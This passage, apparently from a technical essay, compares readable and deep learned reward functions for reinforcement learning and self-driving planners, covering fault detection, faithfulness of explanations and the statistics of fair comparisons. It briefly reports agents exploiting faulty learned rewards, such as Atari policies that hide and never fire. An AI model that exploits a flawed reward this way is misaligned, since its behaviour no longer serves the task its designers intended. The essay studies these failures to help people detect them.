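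Explanations of deep agents need the same kind of test, with a control group, because an explanation that looks reasonable to its designers may not help other people understand the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 non-experts into four groups who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent. Another saw bars that split the agent's predicted reward into named components. A third saw both, and the control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

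### Finding and correcting a fault

Engineers usually read a reward function to find out what is wrong with it, so the most relevant test is whether they can detect faults. An evaluator can take a reward function that works, add a fault to some copies, and ask readers which copies they would reject. The sound copies matter as much as the faulty ones, because a reader who rejects nine of ten faulty copies and eight of ten sound ones has a detection rate of 0.9 but can barely tell them apart.

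It is easier to plant the same fault in the formula and the network by biasing their training data than by flipping the sign of a weight in the formula, because no single parameter of the network plays the same role. Readers of the network should also get the best available tools, since engineers wouldn't inspect it by looking at its parameters. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) presents one such tool, which shows pairs of similar trajectories with their rewards. If driving straight earns 4 points and swerving towards the next lane earns 2, a reader may guess that the reward discourages swerving. A model that stood in for a human reader learned a substantial part, but not all, of a deep reward from such pairs. People might learn more or less.

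Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, present a method for finding and correcting faults in a learned reward. In their driving example, the demonstrations show a driver stopping for a pedestrian with two dogs. The driver would also stop for a dog alone, but the data fit a reward for stopping only when a pedestrian and dogs appear together. With their method, a person picks a situation and sees how much each feature contributes to the reward there. If the contributions look wrong, the person compares explanations from other rewards that fit the data and chooses the one closest to what they want, and the algorithm learns from that choice. The method can repair both linear and deep rewards, but someone has to think of checking a situation with a dog alone. With a readable rule, they could see the condition "pedestrian and dog" without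 thinking of that situation first.

People who can read a reward function can still set its weights badly. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people who use reinforcement learning in their work, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Participants could see how the features worked, which landing an expert preferred in each of 15 pairs, and how many points their current weights gave to each landing. Six of them also saw a score, based on Kendall's τ, for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. Policies trained with the final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for those six, and in 20 per cent for the five who had not seen the score (p = 0.042).

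The standard error for those five people was also 20 percentage points. If it describes the variation between them, one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. So most of these practitioners could read the eight weights but failed to set them correctly. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average. In an earlier experiment, also with 11 people, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested the easier task of choosing between finished rewards, and the same kind of score raised the success rate by 41 per cent. These groups are small, but the difference between reading a formula and knowing what to change in it is large enough that a test should count a correction only if it improves the system's performance.

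### Reading a reward before training a policy

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, by Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown, gives the clearest example of a reader finding a fault early. Kalra and Brown used CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. The true reward is one point for each time step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. An oracle used this reward to compare 200-step runs in which the cart moved at random. The pole usually fell long before the cart left the permitted range, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position.

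The researchers trained a neural network and a differentiable tree on these comparisons. The tree had three tests and four leaves, and its tests were gradual so that back-propagation could adjust them. Because its only inputs were the cart's position and the pole's angle, the researchers could plot each test against both. The tests depended mostly on the angle, and none showed a clear boundary at a position of 2.4 units. Anyone who knew that position mattered could see this flaw before training a policy.

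The policies confirmed the problem. The table shows the average true reward, out of 200, over ten training runs.

| Start of the test | Tree, soft output | Tree, single path | Network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Near the track edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

The fault doesn't show when the cart starts at the centre, because keeping the pole upright also keeps the cart on the track. G for the network against the single-path tree is 156.3 − 200.0 = −43.7, so an evaluator who tested only from the centre would approve a faulty tree. Both learned rewards failed when the cart started near the edge. The network's higher average there comes from a few lucky runs; the middle half of its runs averages 8.8, compared with 7.9 for the single-path tree. Reading the tree did not improve its policy, but it let an evaluator see the problem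 without training one. With the network, an evaluator could find the problem only by training a policy and thinking to start it near the edge.

Kalra and Brown then used grids in which every square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. The learned reward functions took the pixels as input. The table shows the return as a percentage of the best possible return, averaged over 100 grids.

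| Reward | Digits 0 to 3 | Digits 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Tree, soft output | 98.06 | 97.3 |
| Tree, single path | 95.27 | 92.9 |
| Random behaviour | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The soft tree comes within 1.5 points of the network on both grids. The more readable single-path output is 4.2 points behind on the small grid and 4.8 on the large one. In both rows, the trees' leaves could take any value between a minimum and a maximum. Trees that had to choose from a fixed list of rewards reached only 71.7 and 79.6 per cent, so a poor choice of leaf type would have made the performance lost to readability look several times larger.

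To interpret the trees, the researchers switched pixels on and off and mapped how each one affected the tests. In the small tree, which had three tests, they could see that one test distinguished a 1 from a 2 by the vertical stroke in the middle. The tree for ten digits had 15 tests, and they found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the images. They therefore gave up 4.8 points on the large grid for a reward they could only partly interpret.

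The last experiments used video frames from two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider. The researchers looked at the frames that each test in the tree sent most confidently to the left or to the right. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with missing bricks rather than the act of hitting a brick. The Beam Rider tree gave no reward for the yellow flash of an exploding enemy, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Policies trained on the tree and on a network both learned to hide at one end of the screen and never fire. Using a tree reduced performance more than it had on the grids. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the network scored 48.9 in Breakout and the best version of the tree scored 29.3. In Beam Rider, the scores were 254.9 and 94.9.

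In all of these experiments, the readers had built the trees and knew the true reward. An engineer seeing a tree for the first time, without knowing whether it has a fault, would probably find fewer faults.

### Named concepts in a driving planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, kept a deep driving planner and gave it some readable intermediate values. They started from a version of DriveIRL that turns each candidate trajectory, together with the scene, into a list of numbers z and computes a reward from it. Their addition, CW-Net, replaces the last step:

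reward = R′(C(z))

C is a classifier that estimates how strongly concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle" apply, and R′ computes the reward from those values alone. Training fits the concept values to labelled driving scenes and the rewards to the original planner's choices, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Because R′ is a neural network, CW-Net names the inputs to the reward but doesn't give a readable function for computing it.

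In simulation, CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, with differences of less than 1 per cent. Its concept classifier was much less reliable. Averaged over the concepts, recall was 77 per cent but precision was only 23 per cent, so most reported concepts were not present in the scene. For cyclists, the classifier failed almost completely.

The researchers then put CW-Net in a real car on closed roads, with an experienced safety driver who could see the concept values on a screen. They describe three events:

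- The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it started again.
- The car braked beside a traffic cone, and the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. The car braked in the same place after the team removed the cone.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more cautious and began the later tests at lower speeds. The planner had in fact chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and separate safety rules had stopped the car.

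The driver's beliefs and starting speeds changed in a sensible direction each time, but three events without a comparison group can't show how often this would happen. To get a larger sample, Kenny and colleagues showed videos of the events to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanation and half saw a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone then rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 with the general statement. The study measured whether people gave up a wrong belief, which is easier than predicting what the car will do next.

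### Whether the explanation matches the calculation

An explanation can change people's minds without being correct. The online study originally included a fourth event, in which the car braked and the screen again showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The researchers excluded this event after finding that the car had actually braked because of a failure in the part that generates candidate trajectories. The incorrect explanation had significantly shifted people's ratings here too, so it would pass a test that measures only whether people accept an explanation.

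*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) gives a strict definition of a faithful explanation for models made of rules. The explanation must contain every condition that led the model to its decision. The short program in the truck example gives −100 whenever the gap is below two metres, so "the gap was below two metres" is a faithful explanation of that score, and "the car made a lot of progress" is not. The definition also allows extra conditions. "The gap was below two metres and progress was above 200" is faithful, but it leaves the reader unsure whether the program would reject a slower close pass. Faithfulness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for predicting a reward from its explanations.

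Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward depends only on the concept values. That is true, but the values probably carry information that their labels don't describe, because CW-Net reproduces the planner's driving almost exactly while recognising the concepts poorly. For example, "at an intersection" describes the scene whichever candidate the car picks, so the label alone can't rank the candidates. The pick-up event is even weaker evidence, because the team used a variant in which the concept values ran alongside the planner and had no effect on the reward.

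An evaluator can test faithfulness by changing what the explanation names and recomputing the reward. Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory, but it didn't establish that the stopped-vehicle concept made the car brake. To check this, an evaluator could set the concept's value to zero inside the network. If the planner still chose to brake, the explanation would be wrong. A weighted sum of named features passes this test automatically, since the formula people read is the one the planner uses. But the formula explains only the score. In the cyclist event, the safety rules caused the stop, so even a perfect explanation of the reward would not have accounted for it.

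### Interpretability in units of performance

If readability helps people find faults, one can express its value in the same units as G:

V = p × (d_structured − d_deep) × H

Here p is the probability that the learned reward has a serious fault that ordinary tests miss. Each value of d is the probability that a reader finds and corrects such a fault in one form of the reward, and H is the harm that correcting it avoids. The structured reward is the better choice if V is larger than G.

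The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet will drive ten million kilometres with a new reward. The deep version saves 420 dollars' worth of travel time per 10,000 kilometres and causes no more collisions in tests, so G is 420,000 dollars. The probability of a serious hidden fault is 0.2. In a trial with planted faults, 14 of 20 readers find and correct the fault in the structured reward, and 6 of 20 in the deep one with explanation tools. If a fault would cause harm H of 10 million dollars, V = 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 10,000,000 = 800,000 dollars, and the structured reward is better. If H is only one million dollars, V is 80,000 dollars and the deep reward is better. V equals G when H is 5.25 million dollars.

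With a trial of this size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.4 runs from about 0.12 to 0.68, so the break-even harm could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 million dollars. The formula also assumes that both forms are equally likely to have a fault. Suppose the probability is 0.2 for the structured reward but 0.1 for the deep one, and the harm is 10 million dollars. The expected harm that remains after reading is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 10,000,000 = 600,000 dollars for the structured reward and 0.1 × 0.7 × 10,000,000 = 700,000 dollars for the deep one. The advantage of readability falls from 800,000 to 100,000 dollars, which is less than G.

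p must exclude faults that the performance tests reveal, because those faults have already lowered J. In CartPole, a test that started only at the centre would have missed the fault, so reading the tree would have had a high value. Tests that also start near the edge reveal the same fault in both rewards. Better testing therefore makes readability less valuable, except for finding faults that nobody thought to test for.

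### What standards ask for

Safety standards for automated vehicles mostly cover how the vehicle behaves and how its developer manages risk. ISO 21448, on hazards that can arise without any component failing, and UL 4600, on autonomous products, call for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. UN Regulation No. 157, on the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, calls for a simple explanation of the system's functions and control strategies. None of the three requires a readable reward, and a manufacturer could describe what a planner is meant to do without showing how a learned reward computes its score. US lending law is stricter. Zhong and colleagues point out that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, even if a complex algorithm made the decision. Kenny and colleagues suggest that explainable deep learning may prove essential for meeting safety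 and regulatory standards, but they don't name a vehicle rule that requires it.

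## How to run a fair comparison

A team needs a figure it can trust for the performance gap, G, before it can weigh G against the value of readability, V. Almost every decision in building and testing the two systems can change that figure. The steps below roughly follow the order of the work, but the team should choose its main measure before it runs anything.

### Features, data and computing limits

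The two rewards should receive the same features, computed over the same stretch of time. If only one has a feature for rain, for example, most of the performance gap will come from wet roads. Splitting the results by scene usually reveals this kind of problem.

Both rewards should be trained on the same recordings, with the same random changes applied to them. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained DriveIRL with small random shifts in the car's starting position, heading and speed, so that it would learn to recover from errors. Without the shifts, its tailgating rate rose from 0.015 to 0.055. If only one of the two rewards were trained with such shifts, they could differ by that much for reasons unrelated to readability. Training and test scenes should also come from different drives. Otherwise a large network can memorise a particular junction, and its advantage will shrink on roads it has never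 seen.

In preference learning, a reward may influence its own training data. In experiments by Bewley and colleagues, the aircraft flew 200 flights during learning, guided by the reward learned so far, and the oracle compared those flights. The trees and networks therefore had 1,000 comparisons each, but of different flights. This is a fair way to test which learning procedure works better. To isolate the effect of the reward's form, a team should also train both forms on one pooled set of flights.

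The planner should have the same limit for both rewards, set either by number of candidates or by computing time. Suppose a weighted sum can score 2,000 candidates in 50 milliseconds and a network can score 200. Giving both planners 200 candidates isolates the effect of the reward's form. A limit of 50 milliseconds also includes the effect of the network's slower scoring, which a real car would face. If G differs between the two tests, part of it is due to speed.

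### One shared planner or the best planner for each reward

A comparison can favour one form of reward even when every reward is tested with the same planner. A planner that follows the reward's gradient works well with a smooth network but gets no guidance inside a leaf of a reward tree, where the reward is constant. The tree may rank trajectories correctly and still lead to bad driving because the planner never finds the highest-ranked one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced EPIC, calls such cases false negatives.

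In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much the learning algorithm and its settings can change the ranking of reward functions. Their simulated agent in a small grid had to avoid hunger for as long as possible, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. They trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was just 0.07, so a reward's rank under one setting was almost useless for predicting its rank under the other. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

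These figures probably overstate the problem for a driving planner. Booth and colleagues added up performance over all of training, so a reward ranked low if it took a long time to produce good behaviour. They also used hand-made rewards in one small environment. A planner like DriveIRL's scores every candidate on a short list, so it always finds the highest-scoring one.

The invented values of J in this table show how the choice of planner could change the sign of G.

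| Planner | J, structured | J, deep | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the slope of the reward | 80 | 86 | 6 |
| Samples candidates | 84 | 82 | −2 |
| Best planner for each reward | 84 | 86 | 2 |

A team that can't replace its planner needs only the row for that planner. A team choosing a complete system should use the last row and try the same planners with each reward. The sign of G depends on the planner, so this table doesn't support the conclusion that deep rewards perform better in general.

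A quick check can detect a failed search. Both systems plan from the same starting state in one scene, and the tree scores both plans. If the network system's plan gets a higher reward than the tree system's plan, the tree system's planner missed a better option. Scoring both plans with the network checks the network system's planner in the same way.

### With the safety filter on, off or both

Suppose that without a filter, a car crashes six times per 1,000 scenarios with the structured reward and twice with the deep one. With the filter, it crashes once with either reward. Testing only with the filter on would suggest that the rewards are equally good, which is correct for a team deciding what to deploy with this filter. But the deep reward captures more about avoiding crashes, and this may matter in situations the filter doesn't cover.

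It is best to test each reward in simulation with and without the filter, and to count how often the filter rejects the highest-scoring candidate. That count can reveal a difference between two rewards even when their crash rates with the filter are the same. The filter also has drawbacks that a crash count doesn't measure. In the simulated tests of Phan-Minh and colleagues, it reduced tailgating from 0.017 to 0.006 but also reduced progress from 0.986 to 0.971.

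Switching the filter off for the test doesn't remove its influence on training. Phan-Minh and colleagues also used it during training to discard unsafe candidates before choosing the one that stood in for the human demonstration. When they skipped that step, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036. A comparison should therefore state whether each reward was trained with the filter and whether the planner used it.

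They also drove on the Las Vegas Strip with and without the filter. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where this was mandatory. If the filter made no difference and takeovers for undesired behaviour happened at random at the rate of the first drive, there would still be a chance of about 21 per cent of seeing none in the second.

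### Equal tuning

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as a network's learning rate or the penalty for each leaf in a tree. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied them for several learning algorithms and tasks. The result with the worst value of a hyperparameter was within one standard deviation of the result with the best value in only 7 of 126 cases. If a team tunes only the deep reward, G therefore includes the benefit of tuning, which belongs to the optimisation part of the gap.

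The best score found during tuning is biased upward. Suppose a team tries 30 equally good settings for the deep reward, and each measured score has a standard error of two points. The best of the 30 scores will be about four points too high on average. If the structured reward had only one setting, the deep reward would appear about four points better even if the two performed equally well. Testing the chosen settings again with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run or simulation, removes this bias. Eimer and colleagues recommend keeping tuning seeds and test seeds separate, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar two-stage procedure as much better than tuning in a single stage or by hand.

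In its control experiments, *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gave every method 30 hyperparameter search trials of 20 training runs each. On three of the tasks, it then tested the best settings with 100 new training runs. The proposed method had two more hyperparameters to search in the same 30 trials, so an equal number of trials isn't always an equally thorough search. For each reward, a team can plot the best score so far against the number of trials. If one curve is still rising when the search stops, G is not final.

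Equal tuning can take fairly little compute. Eimer and colleagues found that automated searches with a budget of ten full training runs could match or beat the best result from a systematic sweep of 125 runs. Bewley and colleagues chose the tree's settings by informal search and took the network's from earlier work, so more tuning might have widened or narrowed the gap between the two.

### The strongest structured reward

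*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control and recommends a ladder of baselines, from hand-written rules to strong learned methods. For rewards, the ladder could start with a hand-set weighted sum, followed by a learned weighted sum, an additive model with a few pairs of features, a tree and a short program. A team that stops at the weighted sum may blame readability for a performance loss that comes from using a linear model. If G keeps shrinking with each step up the ladder, the team hasn't yet reached the strongest structured reward.

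The interpretable model needs a size limit, since a tree with 2,000 leaves may perform very well but is hardly readable. The team should set the limit in advance, preferably using tests with readers, and then choose the model within that limit that performs best on validation scenes kept separate from the final test.

A very weak baseline is also useful because it shows whether the test can detect bad driving. In Phan-Minh and colleagues' tests, a car that followed its lane at constant speed had a collision rate of 0.161, compared with 0.003 for DriveIRL without its filter. If the two rates had been close, the scenarios would have been too easy to distinguish between two good rewards.

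### Several training runs

Training the same network twice with different seeds gives two different rewards, and testing only one of them on more scenarios doesn't reduce the uncertainty this causes. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20. Testing one trained reward on 10,000 scenarios gives an average score with a standard error of √(2² + 20²/10,000) = 2.0 points. Testing five trained rewards on 2,000 different scenarios each takes the same amount of simulation, but the standard error of the average falls to √(2²/5 + 20²/10,000) = 0.9 points.

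If a team trains each model only once, it may report a gap that disappears when someone else trains the same models. The reported uncertainty can look very small because it covers only variation between scenarios, not between training runs. Reporting each model's best run is also misleading if one model had more runs. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the best of ten runs is on average 3.1 points above the mean and the best of three is only 1.7 points above it, so the model with ten runs gains 1.4 points just from having more runs.

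### The same scenarios and one main measure

Two identical systems can appear different if they are tested in different conditions. Suppose both crash once per 1,000 scenarios by day and five times per 1,000 by night. A test with 10 per cent night driving gives 1.4 crashes per 1,000, and one with 30 per cent gives 2.2. Comparing day with day and night with night removes the difference. Testing both systems on the same scenarios avoids the problem and also reduces the number of scenarios needed, as shown below.

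The choice of main measure matters because a system can win on one measure and lose on another. Phan-Minh and colleagues compared DriveIRL with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. Without its safety filter, DriveIRL scored higher on safety, 0.916 to 0.891, but lower on comfort, 0.830 to 0.898. If two systems with no real difference are compared on six independent measures, there is a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one measure will show a "significant" difference at the 5 per cent level. A reader should be suspicious if a paper emphasises one measure in its abstract and another in its experiments.

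The team should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter. A non-significant result doesn't show that two rewards are equally good, because a small test may miss a large gap. Suppose the team would accept a loss of two points for a readable reward, and the 95 per cent interval for G runs from −1 to 5. The difference is not significant, but the loss could be more than twice what the team would accept. An interval from −1 to 1.5 would support the readable reward.

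### Separating inputs from function

Replacing a weighted sum of named features with a network that takes camera images changes both the inputs and the function. A two-by-two design tests all four combinations of input and function. The values of J in this table are invented.

| Inputs | Structured function | Deep function | Gain from the deep function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | 70 | 74 | 4 |
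| Learned features | 76 | 88 | 12 |
| Gain from learned features | 6 | 14 | |

A comparison of only the first and last combinations would find a gap of 18 points and probably attribute it to the deep function. In fact, the deep function alone adds 4 points and the learned features alone add 6. The remaining 8 points appear only when a system has both. This is the interaction:

interaction = (88 − 76) − (74 − 70) = 8

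One can average the two gains from each change to get a single figure for it. The deep function then accounts for (4 + 12)/2 = 8 points and the learned features for (6 + 14)/2 = 10, which add up to 18.

The four numbers can also help decide what to try next. Here, replacing the function while keeping the named features gains little, so the most promising way to improve the readable reward is to find out what the learned features contain and add it as named features. If the deep function had gained 12 points on the named features too, the first thing to try would be a better structured function, such as an additive model with interactions. A weighted sum of learned features is not readable, so it serves only to explain the gap.

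The way features are learned can bias a comparison between a weighted sum and a deep function. If the feature network trains together with the weighted sum, it can do all the nonlinear calculations itself and leave only an addition for the last step. The deep function would then appear to add nothing. If the feature network trains together with the deep function, its features may suit that function better than the weighted sum. It is fairer to train the feature network on a separate task, such as predicting where other vehicles will go, then freeze it and fit both functions to its output.

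The interaction is harder to measure precisely than a difference between two averages. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the difference between two of them and 2 points for the interaction. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the four crash rates are 8, 4, 4 and 2 per 1,000. The deep function halves the rate with either kind of feature, so there is no interaction when the rates are compared as ratios. There is one when they are compared as differences, because the deep function prevents four crashes per 1,000 with named features but only two with learned ones. The team should choose the scale when it chooses the main measure.

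### Rare failures

If a test of n independent trials produces no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With a crash rate of p, the chance of no crashes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5 per cent when n is 1,000 and p is 0.003. So if both rewards pass 1,000 scenarios without a crash, one could still be several times as dangerous as the other.

Comparing two low rates takes many more trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe the two mistakes that such a test can make. A Type-1 error reports an improvement that isn't real, and a Type-2 error misses one that is. For crash rates p₁ and p₂, the number of scenarios each system needs is roughly

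n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits Type-1 errors to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For rates of one and two crashes per 1,000 scenarios, n is about 23,500 for each system, with about 24 crashes expected for the safer system and 47 for the other. With only 1,000 scenarios each, the more dangerous system would have fewer crashes than the safer one about 18 per cent of the time, and the same number about 21 per cent of the time.

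These formulas assume independent scenarios, but scenarios from one drive share the weather, the road and perhaps some of the same traffic. If the results within a drive have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, 1,000 scenarios, ten from each of 100 drives, contain as much information as about 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 357 independent ones.

### Pairing and difficult scenarios

When both systems drive the same scenarios, only the scenarios in which one crashes and the other doesn't are evidence of a difference between them, because the rest favour neither system. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, checks whether those crashes are split too unevenly between the systems to be explained by chance.

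The p-value for a difference in collision rates can depend heavily on how many scenarios have a collision under both systems. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested on 3,000 scenarios and reported collision rates of 0.003 without their filter and 0.001 with it. If these rates are shares of scenarios, there were about nine collisions without the filter and three with it. If those 12 collisions happened in 12 different scenarios, nine scenarios had a collision only without the filter and three only with it, which gives a p-value of 0.15. If the three scenarios with a collision despite the filter also had one without it, six scenarios had a collision only without the filter and none only with it, which gives a p-value of 0.03. The totals are the same in both cases, so a paper should also report how many scenarios had a collision under both systems.

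In the sample-size calculation, the number of scenarios is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share with a one-sided crash) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Pairing the systems' results by scenario helps only if they tend to crash in the same scenarios. Both systems must also start from the same situation. In a simulator with reactive traffic, the situations diverge as soon as the cars behave differently, so the systems may have fewer crashes in common.

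Choosing difficult scenarios can save even more. Suppose 5 per cent of scenarios are difficult, for example because another car cuts in closely, and 90 per cent of each system's crashes happen in them. The two systems' crash rates are then 18 and 36 per 1,000 difficult scenarios, compared with 1 and 2 per 1,000 across all scenarios.

| Design | Scenarios per system |
|---|---|
| Different random scenarios for each system | 23,500 |
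| Same random scenarios, no crashes in common | 23,500 |
| Same random scenarios, 80% of the safer system's crashes in common | 11,000 |
| Same random scenarios, all of the safer system's crashes in common | 7,850 |
| Different difficult scenarios for each system | 1,270 |
| Same difficult scenarios, 80% of the safer system's crashes in common | 610 |

A team can work out the overall difference in crash rates from the difference in difficult scenarios only if it also knows how common those scenarios are and how often the car crashes in ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of scenarios are difficult, and switching from a structured reward to a deep one reduces crashes in them from 18 to 10 per 1,000. The deep reward also makes the car brake for no reason, which raises crashes in ordinary scenarios from 0.1 to 0.6 per 1,000. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 1.00 per 1,000 with the structured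 reward and 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.07 with the deep one. A team that tested only difficult scenarios would choose the deep reward, even though it leads to more crashes overall. The team therefore also needs a sample of ordinary driving.

The definition of "difficult" must not depend on how either system performed. Developers tend to collect scenes in which their current car crashed. If that car uses the structured reward, a car using any new reward will look better on those scenes, even if it crashes just as often elsewhere. Defining difficult scenes by a rule such as "another car cuts in less than ten metres ahead" avoids this bias.

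### Graded scores and early stopping

Robot experiments rarely have hundreds of trials. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60 in tests of robots that handle objects. A graded score distinguishes a robot that completes 90 per cent of its task from one that never moves. They point out that both count as failures if the test records only success.

Their method, N-SCORE, also lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. Looking repeatedly at an ordinary test and stopping when it becomes significant produces too many false alarms. With five equally spaced looks, the 5 per cent error rate rises to about 14 per cent. N-SCORE instead keeps a running measure of the evidence, X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

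new X = old X × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old systems, between 0 and 1, and ξ determines how much X changes in response to them. The method sets ξ from the results of earlier trials. If the new system is no better on average, X has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and declare an improvement when X reaches 20.

For example, if ξ is fixed at 0.5 and the deep reward scores 0.9 and the structured one 0.7 in every pair, X grows by 10 per cent per pair and reaches 20 after 32 pairs. If the trials were instead scored as pass or fail, with a pass requiring 0.95, both systems would fail every trial and X would stay at 1. To allow for either system scoring higher, the evaluator can run the test in both directions and raise the limit to 40, which takes 39 pairs to reach in this example.

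On real and simulated robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50 per cent fewer than the best sequential methods for pass-or-fail results. An earlier sequential test, from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the methods that existed then. These savings apply to the average score. A crash in one scenario out of 1,000 barely changes that average, so a graded score for progress can't replace a crash count.

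### Miles on real roads

On real roads, the events are even rarer and no situation happens twice. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same figure. If one reward led to deaths at that rate, showing that another led to 20 per cent fewer would take about 32 billion miles with each, at the same power and error rate as before.

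Recent fleets have driven far enough for researchers to measure the rates of more common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where people would have had about 203, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

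The crash rates of two rewards in the same car would probably differ much less than those of Waymo's cars and human drivers did. If one reward led to 1.28 crashes per million miles and the other to 20 per cent fewer, detecting the difference would take about 276 million miles with each. The article that Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to gives a total of 271 million autonomous miles for Waymo's whole fleet by September 2026, which is less than the test would need for either reward alone.

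The required distance grows quickly with the severity of the crashes being counted. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) gives Waymo's rates in Phoenix as 0.58 crashes with any injury per million miles and 0.01 with a serious or fatal injury. Detecting that one reward halves the rate of injury crashes compared with another would take about 81 million miles with each reward, or about 4.7 billion if only serious and fatal injuries count. Counting every contact gives more events, but 40 per cent of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour. A reward could reduce those collisions without preventing any injuries.

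A road test can check whether simulated results on common events, such as hard braking and takeovers, carry over to real traffic. The team should assign the two rewards to cars and days at random, so that neither is tested in more rain or rush-hour traffic.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- Do both rewards get the same inputs? If one uses named features and the other uses images, look for the two missing combinations before attributing the gap to the function.
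- Did both learn from the same data with the same preparation? Look for added noise or filtering that only one of them received.
- Is the planner the same, and does the paper test another one? A result from a single planner may not hold for others.
- Was the safety filter on during training and testing? If the crash rates are equal, look for the number of times it intervened.
- How many settings did the researchers try for each reward? "Default settings" for one and a search for the other is a warning sign.
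- What is the strongest structured reward? A hand-set weighted sum alone says little about readable rewards in general.
- How many training runs are behind each average, and does the uncertainty include the variation between them?
- How many crashes are behind each crash rate? Multiply the rate by the number of scenarios. If the answer is three against nine, find out how many happened in the same scenarios.
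- Who chose the scenarios, and did the choice depend on where one of the systems had failed?
- Did the researchers name the main measure and the smallest important gap before the test? If they claim that two rewards perform equally well, check whether the interval for G excludes a loss that would matter.

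## How to test rewards under strong optimisation and new conditions

Suppose a car drives better with the deep reward in a fair comparison. That result holds for the number of candidates the planner scored and the roads the car drove on. Scoring more candidates on a faster computer, or driving on icy roads in winter, can shrink the performance gap, G, or reverse its sign.

### Why more planning can reverse the gap

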